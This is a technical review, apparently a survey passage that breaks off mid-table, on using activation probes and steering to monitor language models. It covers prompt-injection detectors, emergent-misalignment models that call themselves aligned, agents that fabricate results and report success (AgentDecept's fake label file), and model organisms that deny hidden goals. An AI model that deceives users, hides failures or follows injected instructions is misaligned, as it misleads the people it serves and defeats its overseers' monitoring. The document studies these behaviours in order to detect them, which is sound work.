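Even when a push at an early layer changes the right thing, the effect may not last. *Stories in Space* (2026) used probes at later layers to track a single-layer push and found that its effect faded within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair by the model. Pushing a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that probe accuracy and steering benefit were uncorrelated across the layers of one model (0.004) but clearly correlated in another (0.64).

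### What steering and activation patching can prove

Researchers who edit facts in language models ran into the same problem earlier. They edited the components that seemed to store a fact and, when the model's answer changed, concluded that they had found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the places singled out by causal analysis can differ from the best places to edit. It also argued that a successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, that no other location would be better, or that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger.

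If adding a direction at layer 8 changes the behaviour, something after layer 8 responds to that direction, at the tokens and strength the experimenter used. This doesn't show that layer 8 computed the property, or that the model relies on the direction in ordinary runs. Erasing the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the direction could be wrong or could have been added at too late a layer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that was limited to non-causal methods because its probe direction steered poorly.

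Activation patching avoids one weakness of steering, which is that a large artificial push can produce activations that never occur naturally. If the experimenter copies the vector at one layer and position from run B into run A, and m is the score of interest, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, the share of the effect that passes through that point is

(m_patched − m_A) / (m_B − m_A)

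Doing this at every layer shows when information becomes important at a position, as it did for the user's opinion in the sycophancy experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The same test on the tokens of a user's message would show the last layer at which changing their activations still affects the output, so any steering at those tokens would have to happen by that layer.

Patching copies everything that differs between the two vectors, so the prompts have to differ in as little else as possible. An experimenter can also copy only the part that lies along a probe's direction v, scaled to length 1:

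h′ = h_A + ((h_B − h_A) · v) v

This patch changes the vector by an amount that occurs in a real run, and it tests the direction itself. If the whole patch changes the answer but this one does not, the model is using something that the probe's direction does not capture.

Neither version by itself separates what the model perceives in the text from what it will do, and nor does steering. To separate them, the experimenter needs cases from a divergence set and must measure both the model's judgment of the text and its reply, as Bajwa and Poesio did for steering.

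### Self-assessment and harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) produced six such models from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. They asked each model harmful-advice questions and asked it to rate itself, for instance as aligned or misaligned.

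In three of the models, self-reports did not match behaviour, so a monitor that relied on those reports would have passed all three. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the description of an aligned AI as the one they resembled. Yet they gave a harmful reply in at least one of ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

Weckauff and colleagues trained separate probes for self-assessment and harmful behaviour at every eighth layer. The self-assessment probes had AUROCs above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards (13% depth). The harmful-behaviour probes had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.95 and did best around layers 32 to 48 (50–75%). Probes trained on one label did not transfer reliably to the other, and the two difference-of-means directions were nearly at right angles in every model.

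These results don't show that the model forms its view of itself in early layers and determines its behaviour in later ones, because all the activations were averaged over replies it had already written. A self-assessment is often a single word or number, which an early layer can identify from the token itself, whereas recognising harmful advice depends on the meaning of the reply. The right angle between the two directions is also weak evidence, because they came from entirely different prompts. A fairer comparison would match the questions in form, read both directions before the reply begins, and then steer along each to see whether it changes the self-assessment, the advice or both.

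## Injected instructions that a model may or may not follow

Suppose an agent opens a file to pay its user's bill and finds an instruction to send money to a different account. This is an indirect prompt injection, which Kale and Vishwanath define as text in a tool's output with instructions for the agent to do something other than what its user requested. Once the agent has read the instruction, the instruction is perceived content. Making the transfer would be upcoming behaviour, but agents often don't follow such instructions. In Kale and Vishwanath's runs with one common type of attack, the agents carried out the attacker's task 9% to 30% of the time.

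A developer may need to detect injected text or predict whether the model will follow it. A lightweight first filter only has to find injected text, because it passes whatever it flags to a slower second check. Predicting whether the agent will obey matters more for a monitor that blocks requests, since blocking an injection that the agent would have ignored also stops the user's own task. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B while it classified the sentiment of texts. The model ignored between 235 and all 500 of the attacks, depending on how the developer's instructions were worded, while a monitor that perfectly detected and blocked injected text would have blocked all 500 with every wording.

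### What the standard probes had learned

Kale and Vishwanath tested six open models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, a messaging service and travel booking. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. The probes read the last token before the agent's reply.

Their "standard probe" follows a recipe from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The positives are moments in attacked runs when the latest tool output contains injected text, and the negatives are all other moments in those runs. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and how much the agent has just read. A logistic regression on seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, reached an AUROC of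 0.91 to 0.98 without using any text or activations. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) earlier raised a similar objection to a probe on a multimodal agent, using a baseline of four metadata values.

The problem showed up on the clean twins and look-alikes. Kale and Vishwanath also tried harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and plain-text attacks, which contain the attacker's request without its formatting. They then trained a probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its negative examples. The table gives medians over the six models at the default threshold. "Seen" means new tasks in applications from the training data.

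| Detector and applications | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, seen | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Probe with matched negatives, seen | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Text-only, matched negatives, seen | 0.99 | 8% | 4% | 11% | 85% |
| Standard probe, new | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
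| Probe with matched negatives, new | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |
| Text-only, matched negatives, new | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe's AUROC against the twins was above 0.5, so it did detect part of the injection. But it also responded to the moment in the conversation and to anything formatted like an attack. In seen applications, adding clean twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of injection-free moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%, so matching the moment matters as well as adding clean data.

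The text-only baseline counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. It separated attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe did, perhaps because AgentDojo reuses a few attack templates with distinctive wording. But its threshold did not transfer to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, the baseline flagged 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the matched probe flagged 82%. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the new application's own normal traffic, the baseline flagged 87% and the matched probe 74%. The standard probe also flagged 87%, because a threshold that strict is above most clean twins' scores, which hides much of the shortcut's effect.

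Earlier work on task drift, a model's departure from its user's task, removes the conversation in a different way. Kale and Vishwanath describe TaskTracker, a 2025 detector by Abdelnabi and colleagues, which uses the change in activations as the model reads external text:

Δh = h_after − h_before

The subtraction holds the conversation fixed but doesn't remove the formatting shortcut, because a harmless notice formatted like an attack also changes the activations.

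### The best layer depends on the test

Among the layers that scored within 0.005 of the best on a held-out fifth of the probe's training data, Kale and Vishwanath chose the one closest to the middle of the model. They fixed this tie-breaking rule before looking at any test data.

They then measured how well the probes at each layer separated attacks from clean twins in new applications. Probes at the earliest layers transferred worst. The middle layer was best in three models, but its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's in the two Nemotron models and 0.08 below in Qwen3.5-9B, whose best layers were early. Dong and colleagues studied four of the same six models with the same benchmark and label, but compared attacked moments with other moments.

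| Model | Best layer in Dong and colleagues' test | Middle layer in Kale and Vishwanath's twin test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 (94%) | best |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 24 (83%) | best |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 (88%) | best |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 (6%) | 0.08 below the best |

The late peaks in the first three models may partly reflect where the moment falls in the conversation, a cue that the clean twins remove. They may also mean very little, because when Dong and colleagues tried neighbouring tokens around the start of the reply, the best layer in Qwen3-8B was 24 at one token (AUROC 0.980) and 34 at the next (0.976). They also chose the layers by their scores on the test data, and they present the results as a description of the models, not as a selection method.

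The early peak in Qwen3.5-9B is better supported, since it appears in both studies. The 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 also peaked early in Dong and colleagues' test, at 29% and 28% depth. The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3 peaked much later, at layer 92 of 93. No single depth would suit all these models, even for a monitor that only has to detect injected text.

### Attacks that the agent followed or ignored

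Kale and Vishwanath's labels record whether the agent has read injected text, so none of their probes learned to predict whether the agent would obey it. But they used AgentDojo's success check to score the probes separately on followed and ignored attacks. In new applications, the matched probe separated followed attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, depending on the model, and ignored attacks from theirs with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.98. The standard probe also did at least as well on followed attacks as on ignored ones in every model.

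The attacks that the probes miss tend to be harmless, which is useful for a filter. This pattern might also suggest that the probes partly detect whether the model will obey, but differences between applications could produce it too. In Qwen3.5-9B, with the threshold set on the test application's traffic, the matched probe missed 99% of attacks in the office application and at most 44% in any other. Dong and colleagues found that this model followed only 0.1% of attacks in the office application, compared with 27% in messaging and 35% in banking. A probe that transfers badly to office documents will therefore miss mostly attacks that the model ignores, whether or not the probe responds to the agent's decision.

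Other probes show the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on the same prompts in Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 1,000 harmless prompts as the negatives. In the Qwen model, the PIShield probe had an AUROC of 0.637 for followed attacks and 0.898 for ignored ones, while a version of Dong and colleagues' probe had 0.873 for followed attacks and 0.812 for ignored ones. Both probes read the end of the prompt and were trained on labels for whether an injection was present. In Gemma, too, one probe scored higher on followed attacks and the other on ignored ones.

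Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection may be easy for the model to recognise and to reject, which would explain PIShield's result. They also warn that followed and ignored attacks may differ in wording, length or source. Wording alone can change a harm probe's score, as it did with Karne's requests. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced 234 of Gemma's 2,000 attacks with rewritten versions selected because they worked, and that selection could account for some of the difference.

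A more direct test puts an injection in every example and asks the probe to rank followed attacks above ignored ones. Qin and colleagues trained separate probes for the two questions, both on attention weights. For each attention head, they took the last input token and measured how much of its attention went to the developer's instructions (S_ins) and how much to the untrusted data (S_data):

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

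Their existence probe perfectly separated injected inputs from clean ones in all six of their models. According to the figures Gupta and Tembey quote, that probe's score reached only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks the model would follow, while a probe trained to predict that outcome averaged 0.953. The two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about ten attention heads per task, compared with 100 to 300 for the outcome probe.

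On the sentiment task, a monitor that blocked only when both probes gave a high score stopped at most 12.4% of the attacks that the model ignored. At most 3.8% of all attacks succeeded and got past the monitor. This is the best evidence here that a developer can predict, before the reply begins, whether the model will follow an injected instruction. It doesn't identify a layer, because the probes combine heads from the whole network. The second probe may also have learned which kinds of attack tend to work on a given model, and the kind of attack is part of what the model reads.

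Predicting the outcome of a long agent run seems harder than detecting an injection. In Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' residual-stream probes detected injected text in the latest tool output with AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, but predicted whether the attack would eventually succeed with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891. The researchers also had a language model grade the agent's written reasoning at 634 points where the probe for injected text had correctly flagged an injection. By that grading, in 47% of cases the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend against it in its next action.

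### Where obedience appears in the layers

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, measured at different depths how well one direction separated attacks the model followed from attacks it ignored. They built the direction to distinguish instructions from data, using prompts in which the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise. They then applied it without retraining to 192 AgentDojo runs, half of them hijacked.

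In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the direction was near chance at layers 4 to 8 (14–29% depth). Its AUROC rose to 0.817 at layer 12 (43%), fell to 0.727 at layers 16 to 20 (57–71%) and rose again to 0.835 at layer 24 (86%). A direction trained on the outcome might have detected it at an earlier layer. Swapping activations between hijacked and resisted runs had the largest effect at layers 18 to 22 (64–79%). At layer 20, putting a hijacked run's activations into resisted runs made 65.4% of those attacks succeed. After the reverse swap, the attack still succeeded in only 15.2% of the hijacked runs.

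Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-4B, mostly with attacks typed directly by the user. A probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. But replacing the last prompt token's activations with the average from resisted attacks had little effect through layer 18 of 36 (50% depth). The effect peaked at layer 24 (67% depth), where the replacement turned about nine in ten compliant replies into refusals.

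The experiment also included prompts that the model obeyed in some sampled replies and resisted in others. On these prompts, the same patch at layer 24 raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%, so differences between prompts can't explain the effect. As in the blackmail test, a probe at the end of the prompt could estimate only how likely the model was to obey, not which sampled replies would obey.

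Wen and colleagues also report that layer 24 was the best of three layers for detecting attacks, with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. They take this as confirmation that the layer encodes the decision to comply, but it is little evidence for that, because the detector had to separate attacks from harmless queries and a perfect score would require it to flag resisted attacks too. The result does support using layer 24 to detect attacks in what the model reads. Patching a single token also worked much less well in agents and reasoning models, where the decision may be spread over many tokens.

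### A question placed before the probe

A monitor can also add text to the prompt to change the activations it reads. Tillman and Mossing found that adding a task description to the prompt helped probes on GPT-4o to generalise. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such an instruction helps. They added a short suffix after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the suffix's last token. The monitor adds the suffix in a temporary branch of the computation and then discards that branch, so the actual reply doesn't change.

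They compared this suffix with others on three models, using nine sets of malicious prompts that included jailbreaks and injections. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training data. The table shows the average change in AUROC relative to no suffix.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
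| Read the message carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Classify as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |

The A/B suffix shows that the last suffix can't work only by making the model prepare a verdict for the late layers to hold, because nothing tells the model what A and B mean. Naming the real classes did matter at a strict threshold, however. When the probe was allowed to flag only 1% of benign prompts, the malicious/benign suffix raised the share of malicious prompts the probe caught in Llama by 20 percentage points, while the A/B suffix lowered it by 8.

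In Gemma, a classification suffix made the late layers represent different kinds of malicious input more similarly. The average cosine similarity between difference-of-means directions from separate datasets was 0.18 without a suffix and 0.90 with one. David and Fomin think this alignment explains the gain. Their explanation fits Gemma, but Llama's directions already transferred well between datasets without a suffix, and Llama gained the most from the malicious/benign suffix.

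David and Fomin's labels all describe the input, and they did not test tool outputs or measure whether the models obeyed, so they have shown only that the suffix helps with perceived content. They say their layers are about two-thirds of the way through the models, but their appendix lists layer 31 for Llama and layers 27 and 31 for Qwen. Both models have 32 layers, so layers 27 and 31 are at 84% and 97% depth.

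The choice between two late layers could matter as much as the suffix. In Gemma, a probe that pooled the highest-scoring tokens had an AUROC of 0.908 at layer 47 without a suffix and 0.954 with the malicious/benign suffix. At layer 40, its AUROC was 0.956 without a suffix.

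## Agents that hide failures, read across many layers

An agent that can't finish a task can admit it or cover it up. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label's attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

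Nobody told these agents to lie, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a deceptive persona in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on 477 tasks that put pressure on the agent, for example through a corrupted file or a notice from an authority. An automated judge found misleading reports in none of Claude Opus 5's runs and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, excluding runs it couldn't decide.

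### Predicting a false report from earlier steps

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to predict a false report from the preceding steps. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, met one of five obstacles: a broken tool, a file without the necessary information, a decoy file, or, in two longer workflows, a missing download tool or a file that didn't exist. The agent could report the obstacle, or it could guess, use another source without saying so, or fabricate a result. They trained on 1,500 runs and tested on 500, with each set half honest and half deceptive.

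In every run they marked the decisive step, the first step where the agent's behaviour reveals the outcome. For example, a deceptive agent might create a fake file, or an honest one might admit that something went wrong. The detector reads only the steps before the decisive one.

For each layer, Li and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens that the agent wrote in a step, and then over the steps. They stacked these averages from all the layers into one input, so they never had to choose a layer. The detector learns a measure of similarity, k, that keeps honest and deceptive training runs as far apart as possible. They define a new run's score through its distances from the two groups, and for a single run G this reduces to

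score(G) = 2 · [ mean k(G, deceptive runs) − mean k(G, honest runs) ] + constant

The AUROC was 0.894 when the detector read every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 when Li and colleagues left out the last seven. The two figures cover different runs, because a run needs at least eight steps before the decisive one to be in the second test. These longer runs may be easier to classify, so the higher figure may not mean that the detector can give a very early warning. Li and colleagues trained eight detectors, each with a different number of final steps left out, and all eight scored highest on the test that left out seven. Even the detector trained on every step did slightly better on that test than on the one that included every step.

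They also applied the eight detectors, without retraining, to the beginning of each run. The mean AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. The request is already in the prompt at the first step, so the near-chance result there is some evidence that the detectors don't just recognise a type of request. However, the detectors had not been trained on such short openings and could have missed a signal in them. Only longer runs have ten steps, so part of the rise could again come from a change in which runs were scored.

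### A plan, or a situation that tends to produce lies

Seven steps before the lie, the activations might represent a plan to fabricate something, or only the situation, such as three failed downloads and a decoy file with a plausible name. If this model often lies in that situation, a detector can predict the lie without finding any plan. The detector could also use the agent's earlier steps, which are in the text by then, because an agent that will fabricate a result may already have searched less thoroughly.

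Li and colleagues interpret their signals as predictors of behaviour, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent. A stronger claim would be hard to support with their data. They ran the agent at temperature 0, so it always picked the most likely next token, and the same task should produce the same run each time. The honest and deceptive runs therefore mostly come from different tasks, and they differ in what the agent read as well as in what it then did. A penalty during training discourages the detector from using differences between the five types of task, but tasks of the same type also differ. Li and colleagues report no text-only classifier for comparison.

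A method from *AgentDecept* could provide a good control. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of Gemini models' runs to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its layer 27. GLM played no part in Gemini's decisions, so its activations could only reflect what it had read. The probe still detected explicit false claims with an AUROC of 0.979. This was easier than predicting a lie, because the transcripts included the false report, but a replay of Qwen's transcripts could stop just before the decisive step. If another model's activations then predicted Qwen's lies as well as Qwen's own activations do, the detector would probably be reading the situation. This would be the agent version of Mishra and colleagues' comparison, which looked for requests on which two models disagree.

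Neither detector is precise enough to act on alone. At the threshold Li and colleagues used for steering, theirs flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive test runs and also 48 of the 250 honest ones, or 19%. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught 56.8% of the runs with false claims when it could flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it could flag 1%. Those are false-alarm rates per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would raise one in

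1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

of honest runs. A warning of this kind could still be useful for deciding which runs deserve a slower check. For that purpose it matters little whether the detector reads a plan or a situation that tends to produce lies. It matters a great deal if the developer wants to treat the alarm as evidence that the agent is about to deceive someone.

### Steering the flagged runs

Li and colleagues then tried to correct the runs their detector had flagged. At each layer, they took the difference of means between honest and deceptive runs within each type of task, then averaged these differences over the types. They added the resulting directions to the most recent token at every layer while the agent continued.

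Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest, 88 stayed deceptive and 7 broke down. The share of honest runs in the whole test set rose from 50% to 71.6%. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest (27%) became deceptive. Any push that disturbs runs will make some deceptive ones honest and some honest ones deceptive, and Li and colleagues report no comparison with a push in a random direction. Some of the 121 corrections may therefore have nothing to do with honesty, although the gap between 56% and 27% suggests that the direction itself has an effect.

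The experiment steered every layer, so it doesn't show which layer matters. It also doesn't establish what the detector reads, because steering can change behaviour by changing how the agent represents the obstacle.

### Knowing falsehoods and the follow-up question

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. This target doesn't require a theory of intent. They attribute belief in a fact to the model on any of three grounds: the context clearly establishes the fact, the model reliably states it when nothing pushes it towards another answer, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. They call a falsehood contextual when the context alone shows that the statement is false. All others are introspective, and recognising them requires some knowledge of the model.

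Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, with labels that come from the context or from well-known facts. About three-quarters of it is designed to avoid a common weakness of deception probes, which is that they respond to any conversation containing a lie. Typically, the assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. The label depends only on the last reply in each of the four combinations, so a probe with this weakness will wrongly flag conversations where the assistant lies and then admits it. The label is still a property of the text, though, and other models wrote nearly all of the transcripts. The probes therefore learn to detect perceived content, in this case that the last reply contradicts what came before.

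To monitor a model, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after its reply and fill in the answer themselves, once with "Yes." and once with "No." If s is the probe's score for a falsehood, then

contrast = s("Yes.") − s("No.")

The contrast should be high after a lie, when "Yes." is the false answer, and low after an honest reply, when "No." is the false answer. If an unusual topic raises both scores equally, the subtraction removes its effect.

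The follow-up question resembles the suffix that David and Fomin added to user messages, but it comes after the model has acted. It therefore tests whether the model represents its past reply as false rather than forecasting a lie. For agents, the question comes right after a tool call and before the tool's result, so a monitor could in principle still stop the action. This takes two short extra branches of computation per step.

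All four of their probes read the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% depth. The parameter counts below are for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | How it combines the six layers | Tokens it reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | averages the scores of six separate linear probes | the last one | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | averages the scores of six separate small neural networks | the last one | 6.3 million |
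| EFC | joins the six vectors at each token, then uses the averages and covariances over tokens | the final question and answer | 3.2 million |
| Axial | a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers | the final question and answer | 7.3 million |

The ensembles can drop a layer whose probe learns almost nothing, but every final probe kept all six layers. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden side task, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text.

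### The same denial from two models

The most demanding test used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. Two of them denied having the same hidden goal. One had the goal, so its denials were lies, and the other did not. With the models' written reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

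This divergence set is unusually clean because the question and the kind of answer are the same and only the truth of the answer differs. But the two sets of answers come from different models. Both started as Qwen3.6-27B, and each then received its own adapter, a set of added weights that can shift activations in every conversation. A probe might therefore score one model higher regardless of its answers. In their other tests of these models, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each one, and those probes' scores have different scales. If they also used separate probes here, the difference in scale alone could help separate the two sets.

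The contrast score removes a shift that affects "Yes." and "No." equally, but not one that makes a model treat the two answers differently, so the result needs controls within a single model.

In one such control, each of eight organisms denied having its own goal, which was a lie, and denied having the others' goals, which was true. A probe can't succeed here by recognising the model. The axial probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91. However, the two groups of questions cover different topics, and an organism may respond distinctively to questions about its own goal even when it isn't lying.

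An organism called bird-labs deals with most of that problem. It steers users who ask about graphics processors towards a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers. It has no such goal for free customers, so denying the goal is a lie only on enterprise prompts. On those prompts, the probe separated denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997, and at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials it caught 94% of the lies. On free prompts, the AUROC for the same comparison fell to 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials of this goal.

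The model and the topic are the same on both kinds of prompt, so neither can explain that drop. The word "enterprise" can't explain it either, because the honest denials on enterprise prompts scored low. This is strong evidence that the probe responds to whether the goal is active. The remaining 0.745 might come from the topic, or from a trace of the goal that persists when it should be inactive.

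The study is weaker on wording, because the models wrote their own denials and the false ones could differ in tone from the true ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the transcripts as structurally identical, but the wording may still differ. They could rule out tone as an explanation by running the exact text of each denial through the model once with each customer label.

A simpler method, comparing the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the follow-up question, worked about as well as the axial probe on the eight organisms, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. Most of what the probe found was therefore also visible in the relative probability that the model would admit the lie, even if it would still have answered "Yes". These probabilities concern the model's upcoming answer to the monitor's question, so a signal about its past reply can reach the final layer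 once someone asks about that reply.

The organism with the lowest score answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies doing so. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of its behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. But a wrong answer in the conversation also makes the denial contradict the text, and the probes were trained on contradictions of that kind.

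### What the additional layers contribute

The appendices have some results for single layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with the best one from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, who had built seven of the eight organisms. The earlier probe reads one layer and had a median AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the axial probe. Linear probes on single layers, at four depths between 55% and 90%, had medians from 0.74 to 0.86. The choice among those four layers therefore changed the median by up to 0.12, more than the 0.08 gap between the best of them and the axial probe. The appendix gives only the range, so it's unclear which depth was best.

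Reading more layers did not always help. On the maths organism, the best single layer scored 0.79 and the axial probe 0.70. The probes in this comparison also read the model's written reasoning, which often includes the hidden goal, so many of the lies contradicted text in the context. The layers might rank differently without that reasoning.

The axial probe also reads more tokens than a single linear probe and can learn nonlinear patterns. The experiment changes these along with the number of layers, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the extra layers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question, the four kinds of probe had nearly equal medians, from 0.89 to 0.91. In that setting, an average of six linear probes was almost as good as a small transformer.

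The larger differences appeared at fixed thresholds. In one test, a hint in the prompt pushed models away from the exam answers they normally gave. With a threshold set on FIBS, in all but the two weakest models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the resulting falsehoods and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. Neither ensemble caught more than 42% in any model when the reasoning was removed. On politically sensitive questions to Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the EFC and axial probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest one, while the LinearEnsemble flagged 17% of the deceptive answers. A threshold that carries over to new data is valuable, but the ensembles read only the last token, so the other probes may have done better because they read more tokens.

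Google's results with a single layer make that explanation plausible. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* read one layer from the middle of the model and look for requests for help with cyberattacks, without predicting whether Gemini will comply. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few harmful words hardly change such an average. A probe that also read one layer, but computed attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest, missed 3%.

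On the paper's weighted error measure, the window probe scored 2.6%, the averaging probe 6.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, 2.0%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitor. Google also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the others on:

- score at or below τ₁: allow the request
- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the language model
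- score at or above τ₂: flag the request

The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8% of requests to Flash. In a separate comparison, a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic's researchers have worked on both ways of combining information. The Gemini paper describes a 2025 probe of theirs that updates a running average at every token and keeps its maximum:

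m_j = 0.5 · s_j + 0.5 · m_(j−1)

where s_j is the probe's score at token j. Google's test of this method missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a later Anthropic system, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), which joins the vectors from several layers into one input for a linear probe and scores text as it arrives. Companies that build these monitors have therefore used both single-layer and multi-layer designs.

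### When combining layers avoids the choice

An ensemble and a joint probe treat the layers differently. The LinearEnsemble fits each layer's probe separately and averages their scores. A joint linear probe computes

score = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b

and fits all the weights together, so it can subtract one layer's reading from another's. Suppose, in a much simplified model, that c is 1 if the agent has met an obstacle that often precedes lies, and b is 1 if it is about to lie. An early layer carries c, and a late layer carries c + b because it keeps a record of the text.

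| Case | Early layer | Late layer | Average | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, honest report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obstacle, lie | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| No obstacle, lie | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average is higher for the honest agent than for the agent that lies without an obstacle. The difference between the layers identifies both lies, so a joint probe could find a signal here that neither layer gives on its own.

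But the probe has to learn that subtraction from its training data. If every obstacle in the data leads to a lie and no lie occurs without an obstacle, the early layer, the late layer, their average and their difference all separate the classes perfectly. The fitting method then determines which combination the probe uses. Li and colleagues' detector may have a milder version of this problem, because it reads every layer and its honest and deceptive runs differ in both situation and outcome.

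Combining layers is a good way to avoid choosing a single one when the labels already isolate the right signal and only its depth is unknown. For example, the best layer for detecting injected instructions varied widely between models, and a probe that reads several depths might remove the need to search for the best layer in each model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same six relative depths in models from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, though every probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family.

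Reading more layers doesn't make up for reading a poorly chosen token. Latent Guard averages over all layers, but in Mishra and colleagues' tests, what it detected still depended heavily on which token it read.

If the labels don't isolate the signal, a simple ensemble at least makes the problem easier to find. Its six scores remain available, so a developer can compare the scores from the layers at 30% and 90% depth on runs where an agent met an obstacle and reported it honestly. A joint probe produces only one score, so to find out which layers it depends on, the developer has to retrain it without some of them and test each version on the same runs.

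## How to choose the layer for a given monitor

The best layer depends on the monitor, but the experiments suggest where to start. The table compares the main cases, including a new one involving groups of agents. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had agents debate a committee decision after some had secretly received an instruction to push the option the evidence didn't support. Some of those agents refused, so what an agent had read could differ from what it decided.

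| Study | Two things that can differ | Model | Token position | Depth where content is readable | Depth where behaviour is readable or steerable | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | false examples, model's answer | GPT-J | end of prompt | not measured | just under 50% | logit lens |
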